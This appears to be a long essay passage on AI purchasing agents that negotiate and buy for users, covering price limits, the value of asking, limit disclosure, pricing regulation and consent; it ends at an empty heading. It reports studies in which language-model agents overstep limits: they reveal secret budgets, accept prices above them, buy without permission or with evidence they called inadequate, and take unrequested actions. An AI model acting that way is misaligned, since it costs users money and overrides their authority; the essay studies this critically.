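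Language models show a similar pattern. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained with each other over 50 products, drawn from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Buyers' budgets ranged from 20% below the seller's wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Discounts shrank as budgets grew, and the largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. This is partly because a buyer with a small budget can only close at a low price. But buyers with budgets at or above the retail price also tended to accept as soon as an offer fell within the budget, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible. An agent would probably do better to bargain towards a target based on market prices and use the limit only to decide whether to accept the final offer.

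Some of the models also accepted prices above the budget, at rates from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. A line of ordinary code that compares the price with the budget before accepting would prevent this.

### What one question is worth

Suppose the hotel makes a final offer at a price p, and the agent knows only that the guest's limit is between $125 and $150, with every value equally likely. The guest's gain is their limit minus the price if they make a deal, and zero if they don't. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, scores its buyers the same way.

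If the agent accepts without asking, the guest gains 137.50 − p on average, so the agent should accept any price below $137.50 and refuse any price above it. If it asks first, the guest agrees only when their limit v is above p, and their gain is the larger of v − p and zero. The chance that v is above p is (150 − p)/25, and the average gain in those cases is (150 − p)/2. Multiplying the two gives (150 − p)²/50, so

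value of asking = (150 − p)²/50 − the larger of (137.50 − p) and 0

| Final offer | Average gain if the agent asks | Average gain from the best choice without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $127.50 | $10.13 | $10.00 | $0.13 |
| $130 | $8.00 | $7.50 | $0.50 |
| $135 | $4.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| $137.50 | $3.13 | $0 | $3.13 |
| $140 | $2.00 | $0 | $2.00 |
| $145 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |

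A question is worth most when the final price is $137.50, where the agent has no reason to prefer accepting to refusing. At $130 the agent should accept if it doesn't ask, and an answer would change that decision only one time in five. If the attention needed to answer is worth a dollar to the guest, the agent should ask only when the final price is between about $132 and $143.

The highest value in the table is one eighth of the interval's width. If a year without new records had doubled the width to $50, the best-timed question would be worth $6.25 instead of $3.13. The figures are per night, so a question about a three-night stay is worth three times as much.

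The agent could instead ask for the limit before it starts bargaining. Suppose the hotel's final price is equally likely to be anything from $100 to $175. Two-thirds of the time, the price will fall outside the interval and the answer won't matter. Knowing the limit is therefore worth only about 35 cents on average. If the guest would pay a dollar to avoid the question, asking early loses about 65 cents. If the agent waits and asks only when the final price is between $132 and $143, it gains about 14 cents on average. Asking early can still be better if the answer will apply to many trips, or if the guest may be asleep when the final offer arrives.

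### A stricter rule for accepting

The $137.50 cutoff treats a dollar overspent as no worse than a dollar of missed savings. At that price, the guest would have said no half the time. A designer might prefer a rule that the agent may accept alone only if the guest would agree at least nine times in ten. This requires

(150 − p)/25 ≥ 0.9

and lowers the cutoff to $127.50.

If the agent can't ask, the rule makes it refuse $130, even though the guest would accept that price eight times in ten and gain $7.50 on average. On financial grounds alone, a cutoff of $127.50 is justified only if a dollar of overspending is 81 times as bad as a dollar of missed savings. If overspending is only twice as bad, the cutoff is about $135. The main reason for the stricter rule is therefore that people want to be asked.

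The nine-in-ten rule also makes questions much more valuable. At $130 without the rule, asking adds 50 cents to the gain from accepting. With the rule, the alternative to asking is refusing, so asking adds the full $8.

### Choosing what to ask

In a longer negotiation, the agent may have dozens of possible deals to ask about. In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding (2015) worked out which ones to ask about and when to stop. Their agent may send or accept an offer only after the user has revealed exactly what it is worth to them. Each question carries a penalty that represents the bother of answering.

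In their example, an agent is buying software for Alice. Having no software scores 0.2, and each question costs 0.2.

| Option | Possible value to Alice | Will the supplier agree? | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.37 |
| B | 0.4 to 0.6 | Yes | 0.30 |
| C | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% chance | 0.325 |

The index comes from the Southampton privacy experiment, but with questions to the user instead of quotes from the company. It also accounts for the chance that the supplier refuses, which is why C isn't at the top.

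The agent asks about A first. A and B have the same average value, but A might be worth close to 1, and if it turns out to be worth little, Alice loses only the effort of answering. If A is worth more than 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise it asks about C and proposes that. It doesn't ask about B in either case.

Baarslag and Gerding tested this strategy in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each. For question costs between 0.1 and 0.7, it did significantly better than asking at random, asking about everything, or asking about the deals with the highest expected value. Once a question cost more than about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and walk away. The test favored the strategy because each deal's true value came from the same distribution that the agent believed in, whereas an agent that had counted the employer's $140 room would start with the wrong distribution.

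In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) let the agent make offers while still unsure of their value, and ask questions that only narrow the range of possible values. The agent works out the best sequence of offers it could make now, then the best sequence after each possible answer to a question. The question's value is the average improvement across those answers, and the agent asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

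Suppose a household's energy agent can offer a neighbour either a safe deal worth 0.7 to its user or an uncertain one worth anything from 0.5 to 1. The uncertain deal averages 0.75, so the agent would propose it first. It can ask whether the uncertain deal is worth more than 0.75. A "no" lowers the average to 0.625, and the agent should then propose the safe deal first. The value of this question is

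0.0375 × (chance the neighbour accepts the safe deal) × (chance they accept the uncertain one)

The question is worth about 0.03 if both chances are 90% and about 0.009 if both are 50%. If the safe deal is worth only 0.6, the question is worth nothing, because the agent would propose the uncertain deal first regardless of the answer.

Baarslag and Kaisers compared their method with agents that always asked the question that best split the remaining uncertainty. Across three standard scenarios, including buying a laptop and booking a flight, their agent did better at every question cost. It also beat an agent that asked nothing, as long as a question cost less than 6% of the best possible outcome. Learning as much as possible about the user was the wrong aim, because much of that information has no bearing on the deal. The simulated users always answered truthfully, which is a generous assumption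 because people considerably overstate what they would pay.

By 2020, questioning the user during a negotiation had become the task in the field's annual competition. According to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, entrants received a partial ranking of the possible outcomes and could accept a penalty to learn more from the user.

### What a seller gains from the limit

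All these calculations assume that the hotel doesn't know the guest's limit either. Suppose it does know the interval, and that the room costs it $100 to provide. If it charges p, its expected profit is

(p − 100) × (150 − p)/25

for any price from $125 to $150. This is highest at $125, where the guest is certain to accept. A guest whose real limit is $145 still comes out $20 ahead. If the hotel learns that the limit is exactly $145, it can charge $145 and leave the guest with nothing.

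A hotel can infer the interval from the same records as the agent, using the same methods. Its own records may be better, because its website can log the rooms a guest viewed but didn't book. However, they cover only the guest's dealings with that hotel or chain. Economists have studied pricing based on customers' past behavior for decades, under the name "behavior-based price discrimination". *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition*, a 2005 survey by Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, reviews this research.

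Setting prices based on a buyer's past purchases is less profitable than it looks if buyers expect it. Acquisti and Varian (2001), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, analyse a monopolist whose customers each buy up to twice. Suppose a hotel room is worth $200 per visit to 40% of guests and $100 to the rest, and costs the hotel nothing to provide. Charging everyone $200 on both visits earns 2 × 0.4 × $200 = $160 per guest, while charging everyone $100 earns $200.

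Now suppose the hotel records who paid. It asks everyone for $200 on the first visit, then asks for $200 again from those who paid and $100 from those who didn't. If guests think only about today's price, this earns $160 + 0.6 × $100 = $220 per guest, more than either flat price earns.

But a guest who values the room at $200 and understands the scheme will decline the first time and pay $100 on the next visit. To persuade such guests to buy twice, the hotel has to lower their total for both stays from $400 to $300. It then earns 0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $100 = $180 per guest, halfway between what the two flat prices would earn. Acquisti and Varian prove that earnings always fall halfway in their basic model, so tracking buyers who plan ahead never beats the better flat price. In a mixed population, the simple version of the scheme beats flat pricing only if enough buyers are shortsighted, which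 in this example means more than five sixths of them.

Tracking can still be more profitable than flat pricing if repeat visits are worth more to the keenest customers, perhaps because of a perk. Suppose a perk raises the value of the second stay to $300 for the guests who value the room most and does nothing for the rest. Tracking then earns $220 per guest, while flat pricing earns $200. Loyalty programmes fit this pattern fairly well.

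The result also depends on buyers being able to hide their history, for example by deleting cookies. A personal agent could make this easier and do it every time. But if the agent declines a $200 price on behalf of a guest who would have paid it, it must label the refusal as a tactic so that it doesn't later mistake the refusal for the guest's own choice.

### Language models as sellers

A seller may know that a buyer has a hidden limit and still fail to find it. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), language models sold packages of car options to simulated buyers. The seller could see the buyer's age band, income band and household stage, among other details, but not what they would pay. The seller had up to five rounds to make offers, and its profit was the sale price minus a cost equal to half the options' list price. Each seller faced the same 7,500 buyers.

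| Seller | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple concession rule | 73% | $14,774 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99% | $6,749 |
| Random offers | 58% | $6,572 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 |

The models nearly always settled in the first round, and Kimi K2.6 did so in all 7,500 cases. Their asking prices were too low to reveal how much the buyers would have paid. A longer prompt made DeepSeek V4 Flash an even softer negotiator and reduced its average profit to $4,143.

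This offers buyers little comfort, because the concession rule that more than doubled the best model's profit used no information about the buyer. It started at about 2.2 times the list price and came down in equal steps to 1.1 times. A seller could put that rule in ordinary code and let a language model write the messages.

The dollar figures also depend on buyers accepting well over list price, because the concession rule never went below 110% of it. Real buyers could go to another dealer. A model that accounted for this would set lower prices, which might be the correct choice in a real market.

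### Agents that disclose the limit

Zhu and colleagues instructed their buyer agents not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it readily. In a sample of the conversations, sellers often asked for the budget early and then based their offers on it, even when it was above the retail price. Some buyers then paid more than the retail price without objecting. The stronger models in the test, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, didn't overpay in this way.

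Keeping a price range from sellers is an old idea. In slides from the MIT Media Lab, Morris and Youll present an invented scenario in which a shopping agent looks for a CD player for a user named Brad. The agent tells sellers the model, the delivery deadline, and Brad's name and location, but withholds his preferred price range of $150 to $200. The lowest offer is $137. A seller who knew the range would have had little reason to go below $150. Sharing Brad's name weakens this protection, because a shop that recognises him can look up what he paid before.

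In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how often language models disclose a user's limit and how much disclosure worsens the deal. The models negotiated refunds, bills, rents and sales for simulated users, each with a limit the model was supposed to keep secret. The other side followed a fixed script. If the model disclosed the limit, the other side offered exactly that amount and would not move from it. Liu scored each deal from 0, for terms exactly at the user's limit, to 1, for the best terms a faithful agent could get.

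A simple rule-based agent averaged 0.70. Adding one sentence that stated the limit cut its score to zero.

The 17 language models disclosed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model, and accepted terms worse than the limit in 1% to 26%. All but one disclosed the limit more often than they accepted worse terms. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model overall, rarely disclosed a limit but did so in a dispute with an internet provider. The provider offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165, then threatened a formal complaint unless the provider agreed to at least $145, which was the user's limit. They settled at $145.

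To isolate the effect of disclosure, Liu edited two models' opening messages to include a sentence stating the limit. The model's score fell by about 0.3 in cases where it hadn't disclosed the limit on its own and reached a deal both with and without the sentence.

That is probably a worst case, because the script exploits every disclosure perfectly. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), some language models received the other side's reservation price at the start but often failed to take advantage of it, a finding Liu cites. The 17 models were also fairly small, with downloadable weights, and ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest models of late 2026 may disclose less.

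Agents can also give a limit away without stating it. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) graded disclosures of private information in negotiations between several agents. When the instructions only implied that the information was private, GPT-4 fully disclosed 11% of it and partly disclosed or hinted at another 48.8%. A remark such as "we're quite flexible up to the mid-140s" would fall into the second group and be nearly as useful to a hotel as the exact figure.

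Better instructions may not be enough. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) test agents that represent a seller who wants $15,000 for a used car, would take $12,000, and forbids the agent to reveal this minimum. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. When Liu gave one model a set of instructions based on that test, it broke fewer of its duties but reached a deal in only 26% of negotiations, down from 59%.

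Keeping the limit out of the language model's context would be more reliable. Ordinary code could store the limit, decide each offer and pass only the next price to the model that writes the message. The agent would also have to block that model's access to old chats, where the guest may have mentioned a budget.

### Offers that reveal the limit

An agent can reveal its limit through its offers even if it never states it. Suppose the guest's agent uses the linear schedule over ten rounds, starts at $110 and has a limit of $140. Its next offer is $113. A hotel that knows the schedule can work out that this $3 increase is a tenth of the distance from the starting offer to the limit, so the limit is $30 above $110, or $140.

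Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, tested whether buyers' offers reveal their budgets, using 3,000 simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Three prediction models estimated each budget from the buyer's offers. The estimates were within $300, or 5% of the full range, in 82% to 83% of cases, whereas always guessing the middle would succeed about 10% of the time. These budgets were easy to infer because every buyer used the same formula to set its offers, and its last offer was the budget itself.

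Rani's defence adds a random amount to each offer, with larger amounts in the early rounds. This cut the prediction models' accuracy to between 33% and 40%. A model that adapted to the random offers reached 34%, compared with 33% for the version that didn't adapt.

With the protection, the share of successful negotiations fell from 97% to 90%, and they took about 1.4 times as long. The average final price rose from 89% to 91% of the budget, which Rani counts as an improvement, although the buyer pays more.

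An agent could avoid much of the problem by choosing its offers without using the limit. If the hotel next door charges $130, the agent can start at $110 and move towards $130 whether the guest would pay $135 or $400. The hotel then learns about the limit only if the agent has to refuse a price for exceeding it.

A secret limit offers less protection when the seller's own company stores it. When a shopper asks Amazon's assistant to buy dumbbells once they cost $25, Amazon learns a price the shopper would pay, and it may also be the seller. This doesn't show that Amazon uses these requests to set prices. The same conflict of interest arises for any agent whose maker earns money from sellers.

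### Rules on personalised prices

Regulators have begun to address sellers that set prices by inferring a buyer's limit. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered companies that help sellers set such prices to provide information about their work, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. On 19 August 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on personalised pricing. According to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026), the FTC defines this as using personal data to set a price at what the company believes the consumer would pay.

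Under the FTC's proposal, a company should clearly disclose that a price is personalised, and on what basis, where consumers would reasonably expect everyone to get the same price. The proposal wouldn't ban personalised pricing, and InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* points out that the FTC concedes it lacks the authority to prohibit the practice in all circumstances. Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) notes that the policy covers inferences about willingness to pay and about how likely someone is to compare prices. A buyer's agent could respond to such a notice by checking the price again without logging in.

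Some cities and states go further. On 12 November 2026, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 to stop businesses from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same product. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that businesses face fines of up to $1,000 per violation and that a similar ban in Seattle was signed into law in October. New York's state legislature passed a bill in June that would make New York the third state with such a law, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*.

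The city's ban exempts genuine discounts and loyalty programmes. Loyalty programmes are one of the main ways sellers collect purchase histories, so a hotel could still learn a good deal about what its regular guests pay. It is unclear how these rules would apply to a limit that the buyer's own agent reveals while bargaining.

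## Whether a predicted preference counts as permission

Suppose the hotel guest's agent has left out the employer's room, kept the guest's limit secret and correctly estimated that the guest would pay up to $138 tonight. The hotel offers a comparable room for a non-refundable $135, and the guest isn't answering messages. The correct estimate doesn't settle whether the agent may book the room, because it supports only one of four claims the agent might make about the guest.

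| Claim | Typical evidence | Why the next claim may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The user has paid this price | A receipt | They paid it in an emergency and wouldn't again |
| The user would pay this price | An estimate from bookings and refusals | They would pay $135 for a room, but tonight they are staying with a friend |
| The user wants this deal | They would say yes if the agent asked | They would say yes, but they expect the agent to ask |
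| The user has allowed the agent to commit to this deal | An instruction or an approval | |

Better prediction can narrow the first two gaps, but it can't close the last one, because predicting that a user would give permission is not the same as the user giving it. Most people would lend a neighbour their ladder if asked, but would still be annoyed if the neighbour took it without asking.

Permission can also remain in force after the user's wishes change, as when a limit they typed is out of date. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) makes a similar point about digitally signed payment mandates, which prove that a customer authorised a purchase but not that they would have approved it with full information. Whether the hotel could hold the guest to the booking is a separate, legal question.

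### Cases that differ in one detail

The difference between wanting a purchase and permitting it would hardly matter if people nearly always let an agent buy what they want. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested this in *Preference Is Not Permission*, using cases based on real reviews. They searched Amazon reviews for shoppers who had raised the same concern, such as poor fit, about at least two purchases of clothing, shoes or jewellery. A language model turned each shopper's comments into a profile, a request and a product. For hotels, the researchers took concerns such as noise and cleanliness from Booking.com reviews, which didn't identify individual guests. They made up the prices and refund terms.

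Each profile began with a case in which everything favoured buying. The product suited the shopper's taste, cost 60% of the maximum price they had stated, and could be returned. The description settled their concern, and there was no rush. The researchers then changed one detail at a time, such as by making the sale final or removing the information about fit. A few versions combined several changes. There were 18 versions of each of the ten clothing profiles and five hotel profiles, making 270 cases.

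Fifteen annotators acted as the shopper and chose the furthest step they would let an agent take alone. They could tell it not to buy, to ask first or to buy automatically. One annotator labelled all 270 cases and the others labelled 60 each.

In the fully favourable cases, annotators chose not to buy in 4 of the 63 labels, to ask first in 33 and to allow an automatic purchase in 26. They therefore withheld permission in 37 labels, although nothing was wrong with the deal. Two annotators also co-wrote the study, but the result is similar without their labels, at 25 of 45. The "ask first" labels are good evidence that wanting a purchase differs from allowing it, since there is little point in being asked about something you are sure to reject.

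### What the models bought

Shimizu and colleagues gave the cases to sixteen language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions that ranged from asking whenever in doubt to not bothering to check at all. These are the results under the more permissive instructions, although the exact wording varied between rows:

| Case | How often the models went ahead |
|---|---|
| Everything favourable | 94–97% |
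| Price between 12% and 90% of the stated ceiling | 91–99% |
| Price at 120% of the ceiling | 0.4% |
| Poor match to the shopper's taste | 89% |
| Non-refundable hotel room | 90% |
| Missing or conflicting information about the shopper's concern | About 40% |

The models bought products that were a poor match for the user's taste almost as readily as good matches, even though their instructions included a note that the product was a poor match. The annotators were split on these cases, with 29% of labels allowing an automatic purchase, 47% requiring confirmation and 24% refusing the purchase. Nearly all the annotators wanted the agent to ask before buying anything on final sale. This applies to the $135 room, which the guest couldn't cancel.

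The models made some of these purchases because the instructions in the main test told them that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want interruptions unless truly necessary. Under the most cautious instruction, they went ahead in only 34% of the fully favourable cases, so the differences between rows are more informative than the absolute rates. The purchases made with missing or conflicting information are harder to excuse, because in 60% of them the model had reported that the evidence was inadequate.

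### A ceiling the user never set

Below the price ceiling, price hardly affected whether the permissive models bought. Above it, they almost completely stopped buying, even the ones that otherwise bought most freely. This is reassuring if the user set the ceiling, and every case in the study presented it as the user's own limit.

An agent's software could also put an inferred limit in the same place. Suppose the guest's real limit is $130, but the agent has counted the employer's room and written "hotel limit: $145" in the model's instructions. Judging by the study, the model would probably book at $140 without hesitation. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a summary has turned the guest's $125 booking into a "budget" of $125, the model would almost certainly refuse a room at $150, which is 120% of that budget.

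Shimizu and colleagues did not test inferred ceilings, so this is an inference from their results. A model might be more careful with a ceiling marked "estimated from three bookings, not confirmed". But the same models often bought even when they reported that evidence was missing, so I don't expect a label alone to be enough.

### Learning where one person draws the line

The annotators often disagreed with one another, so no single rule could suit them all. Shimizu and colleagues therefore tried to learn each person's boundary from that person's own labels. They used logistic regression, the logit model with two options, which here were allowing an automatic purchase and withholding it. Suppose that for one person, allowing it scores 1 in a fully favourable case, a final sale subtracts 3 from that score, and withholding scores 0. The chance that they allow the purchase is 73% if they can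 return the product and 12% if they can't. Someone else might start at −2 and rarely allow automatic purchases.

Given 30 to 40 of a person's own labels, the model predicted with a median accuracy of 0.79 whether they would allow an automatic purchase in new cases. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. These results are less impressive than they sound because most people withheld permission most of the time. In a related comparison, always guessing a person's more common answer was right 68% of the time, compared with 82% for the most accurate learned boundary.

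The more important measure for an agent with a payment card is the share of its automatic purchases that the user has allowed. For the learned boundaries, this was only 63% to 65%, so the annotator wanted to stop or confirm more than a third of the purchases they cleared. The best combination of model and instruction did worse, at 56%.

The boundaries also failed to carry over between product categories. A model trained on one person's clothing labels and tested on their hotel labels, or the reverse, chose correctly among the three options 31% to 32% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Models trained and tested on the same category were 83% to 91% accurate. This result comes from the one annotator who labelled every case, so transfer may not fail this badly for everyone.

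Thirty labels per category is a lot to ask of a guest who books only a few rooms a year. The agent could collect them in an afternoon by asking about invented cases, but then it would be relying on what the guest says about hypothetical purchases.

Shimizu and colleagues also turned each annotator's boundary into a short written policy, with rules such as asking before any final sale, and added it to the models' instructions. Without the policy, the models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where the annotator hadn't allowed an automatic purchase. With it, they bought in 11% to 48% of those cases. All sixteen models improved, but on average they also missed more of the purchases the annotator had allowed, 36% instead of 15%.

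The researchers derived each policy from the same cases that the models then faced, so the test shows how well models follow a policy, not how well a learned policy works for new purchases. Even so, one model made nearly half the purchases its policy should have prevented.

The annotators' low agreement limits all of this. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about price and taste. Some of the disagreement must reflect real differences between people, because each annotator's own labels helped to predict their other answers. But nobody judged the same case twice, so the study can't show how much of it came from people being unsure. The annotators were also acting as someone else, with no money at stake, and they came from the researchers' own network.

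### Letting users write the rules

If inference is this unreliable, people could instead state their permissions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking an airport ride. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, including buying a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass.

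One group approved or denied every action. A second group did so only for the actions that a language model escalated, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The 35 people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 31 of them chose it for spending. The assistant therefore asked about 199 of the 245 unrequested actions, and people approved 133 of those 199.

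| | Approved every action | Model escalated actions | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about them | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approval of the $12 insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Average number of questions | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the group with rules blocked reliably less than the group that approved everything, but not reliably less than the other group. It also didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting rules was included.

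I think the evidence that people approved by reflex is mixed. With rules in place, they spent about nine seconds on each question, and their approval rates ranged from 48% for a public post about their travels to 100% for a call to confirm a flight. Some may have wanted the insurance. Yan counts an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, even when the user approved it at the time, so an agent can overreach by this definition without committing the user to anything they hadn't approved. The simulation also involved no real money, which makes it easy to say yes.

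A more worrying result for anyone predicting permission is that some participants changed their answers. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later set an "ask" rule and was asked for approval. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases, so a prediction based on their earlier answer would have been wrong 43% of the time.

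Yan's categories were also broad. "Spend money" covered both a $35 airport ride the user had requested and an unrequested lounge pass, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. People might have been more decisive about a rule with a price limit, such as allowing refundable rooms under $130, but the study didn't include one.

### What 25,590 people agreed to

Shimizu and colleagues cite a news article about a survey of 25,590 people, in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. The figures come from Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, a report by the consulting company Accenture. It surveyed people online in 16 countries in January 2026 and described three levels of delegation:

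| Level | Share of people open to it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out tasks, such as negotiating a deal or reordering | 74% | The agent acts strictly on instructions |
| Choosing a purchase | 32% | The agent chooses within the user's boundaries, and the user approves before payment |
| Buying autonomously | 9% | The agent chooses and pays within the user's boundaries |

Even the 9% were agreeing to purchases within defined boundaries. The report's example is a shopper who delegates grocery shopping but sets a budget of $200 a week. None of the three figures measures how many people would let an agent work out the budget on its own, and I expect that number would be lower. The report also contains a second, unrelated 74% figure for people who would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. Quoted alone, that figure makes people seem much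 more willing to give up control than the 9% does.

In the survey, hotels and flights ranked last for autonomous buying, at 7%, compared with 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and utilities. Shimizu and colleagues instead found hotels ahead of clothing, with annotators allowing automatic purchases in 50% of hotel labels and 25% of fashion labels. But the annotators saw a particular room with a price and a refund policy, while survey respondents considered a whole category. People may be warier of automatic buying in general than of a specific, well-described deal.

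Gartner's *Survey Finds Consumers Want AI Shopping Help, But Not AI Purchase Decisions* (2026) also reports that consumers want AI to find information, compare prices and narrow their choices, but want to make the final decision themselves.

### When acting on a guess makes sense

One argument for acting on inferred preferences is that constant requests for permission defeat the purpose of an automated agent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, and they built a model that predicts which personal data people would let an agent share. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time for its high-confidence predictions. Without any record of a user's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four requests raised that by 10.8%.

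These numbers are encouraging, but the model learned from earlier permission decisions, and the boundaries in the shopping study also came from such decisions. Neither result shows that an agent could use someone's purchase history to learn what it may buy.

Respect for the user can also be a reason not to ask. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, points out that some people would rather not choose, and that forcing them to can be paternalistic. On this view, the right policy depends largely on how much effort the decision takes and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user doesn't want a purchase, and answering a question takes a dollar's worth of their attention. For a $4 bottle of dish soap, the expected loss from buying without asking is at most 20 cents. For three non-refundable hotel nights at $135 each, it is about $20. The agent should therefore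 ask before booking the room but not before buying the soap.

I find this convincing for small purchases that the user can return, but the calculation shows only that asking about soap wastes time, not that the user has agreed to skip the question. They can agree once for a whole class of purchases by telling the agent to restock household items under $10. Many people might welcome this, since 31% of those in the Accenture survey said that trying low-cost, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents. An agent that infers from someone's receipts that they would rather not choose is still making a prediction and doesn't have their agreement.

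An agent can also predict each preference correctly and still make a set of purchases the user would never accept. A user might gladly pay $135 for a room, $90 for shoes or $60 for dinner, but not all three in the week before payday. An agent that checks each purchase only against the limit inferred for that purchase would approve all three. It would also need a limit on total spending, but past purchases are a poor guide to that limit because they show what the user spent, not what they could comfortably afford.

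Without an approved limit, the user also has to notice each mistake and object to it afterwards. They can't point to an agreed number, and the agent's action can always be defended as based on their history.

### Turning an estimate into an approved limit

The simplest fix is to show the user the estimate. The agent could tell the guest that they have paid up to $125 of their own money and declined $150, and ask whether it may book refundable rooms up to a certain price until June. If the guest agrees, they have approved the limit, and that approval could cover several trips.

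Choosing which number to suggest is difficult because many people accept whatever is already on the screen, as the retirement plans showed. A suggestion of $145 could become the limit without the guest thinking about it. An empty box avoids this, but people tend to overstate what they would pay when the purchase is hypothetical. I would suggest $125, which the guest has already paid before. A guest who taps "yes" without reading then agrees only to that price, and one who wants more freedom can raise the limit.

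The screen should also give the guest the information needed to judge the predicted limit. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* lists evidence, alternatives, material changes and the agent's reasons as the conditions for informed approval. For a hotel price limit, the screen could show the guest's past bookings, other rooms available tonight and a warning that prices have risen since the last trip.

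Another design lets inference tighten an approved limit but never loosen it:

price the agent may pay without asking = the lower of the approved limit and the inferred limit

| Approved limit | Inferred limit | The agent may book alone up to | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | $140 | $140 | It asks up to $160 and refuses anything higher |
| $130 | $145 | $130 | It refuses or asks for an exception |
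| None | $145 | Nothing | It asks about every room |

If the agent counts the employer's room by mistake, it can ask too few questions, but it can't exceed a price the guest approved. If its estimate is too low, it asks an unnecessary question, or loses the room if the guest is asleep. Each time the guest approves a higher price, the agent can raise its estimate, up to the approved limit.

An agent can use inferred preferences to question a standing limit that may be out of date, such as an auto-buy request from several months ago. But a recent instruction should override anything the agent has inferred from old bookings.

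The two designs work well together. The agent can propose a limit, get the user's approval, and then use new evidence to decide when to check again. Yan suggests a similar approach to permissions in general, where the system finds a pattern in the user's approvals and proposes a narrower rule for them to confirm. After the guest has approved four refundable rooms under $130, the agent could offer to stop asking about rooms like these and keep asking about everything else. It could also show how many of the guest's past bookings would have triggered a question under the new rule, since people who choose "ask" may not realise how often they will have to answer.

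Yan also proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A hotel agent could hold a room with free cancellation and tell the guest how long they have to cancel. This limits the damage if the guest doesn't answer, but the agent shouldn't record their silence as approval of the price.

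## Who is bound by a deal made under an inferred limit

Suppose the guest never approved a limit. The agent counted the employer's $140 room when it estimated that the guest would pay up to $145, and it booked a non-refundable room at that price. The guest sees the charge the next morning and objects, because they would have paid at most $130. The mistake costs them $15 if they use the room, but someone could lose the whole $145 if they don't.

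The guest probably owes the hotel the money if they gave the agent the power to book rooms. The guest may be able to recover some or all of it from the company that provides the agent, but that is harder to predict and depends largely on the company's terms and local consumer law.

### If the agent were a person

A useful starting point is a human assistant who makes the same booking from the same receipts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control.

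The assistant has actual authority to take an action if they reasonably believe, based on what the guest has communicated, that the guest wants them to take it. "Book me a room" probably authorizes a $145 booking if that is an ordinary price in that city. Neither "book me a room under $130" nor "find me some rooms" does, even if the assistant has accurately estimated that the guest would pay $145.

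Apparent authority depends on what the hotel reasonably believes, and that belief must come from something the guest said or did. If the guest told the hotel that the assistant handles their bookings, a private instruction to stay under $130 won't release them from a deal above that price. Keeping a limit secret is good bargaining, but the hotel then can't know when the assistant has exceeded it.

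Ratification means accepting a deal after it is made. A guest who learns the price and stays in the room anyway has ratified the deal, even if the assistant had no authority to make it. Ratification generally requires knowing the important facts, such as the price.

| Assistant's authority | Does the guest owe the hotel? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Yes | The guest, unless the assistant was careless |
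| Apparent only | Yes | The assistant, if the guest claims the loss from them |
| None, but the guest ratifies | Yes | The guest |
| None, and the guest refuses the deal | No | The assistant, if the hotel claims the loss from them |

### What past purchases can prove

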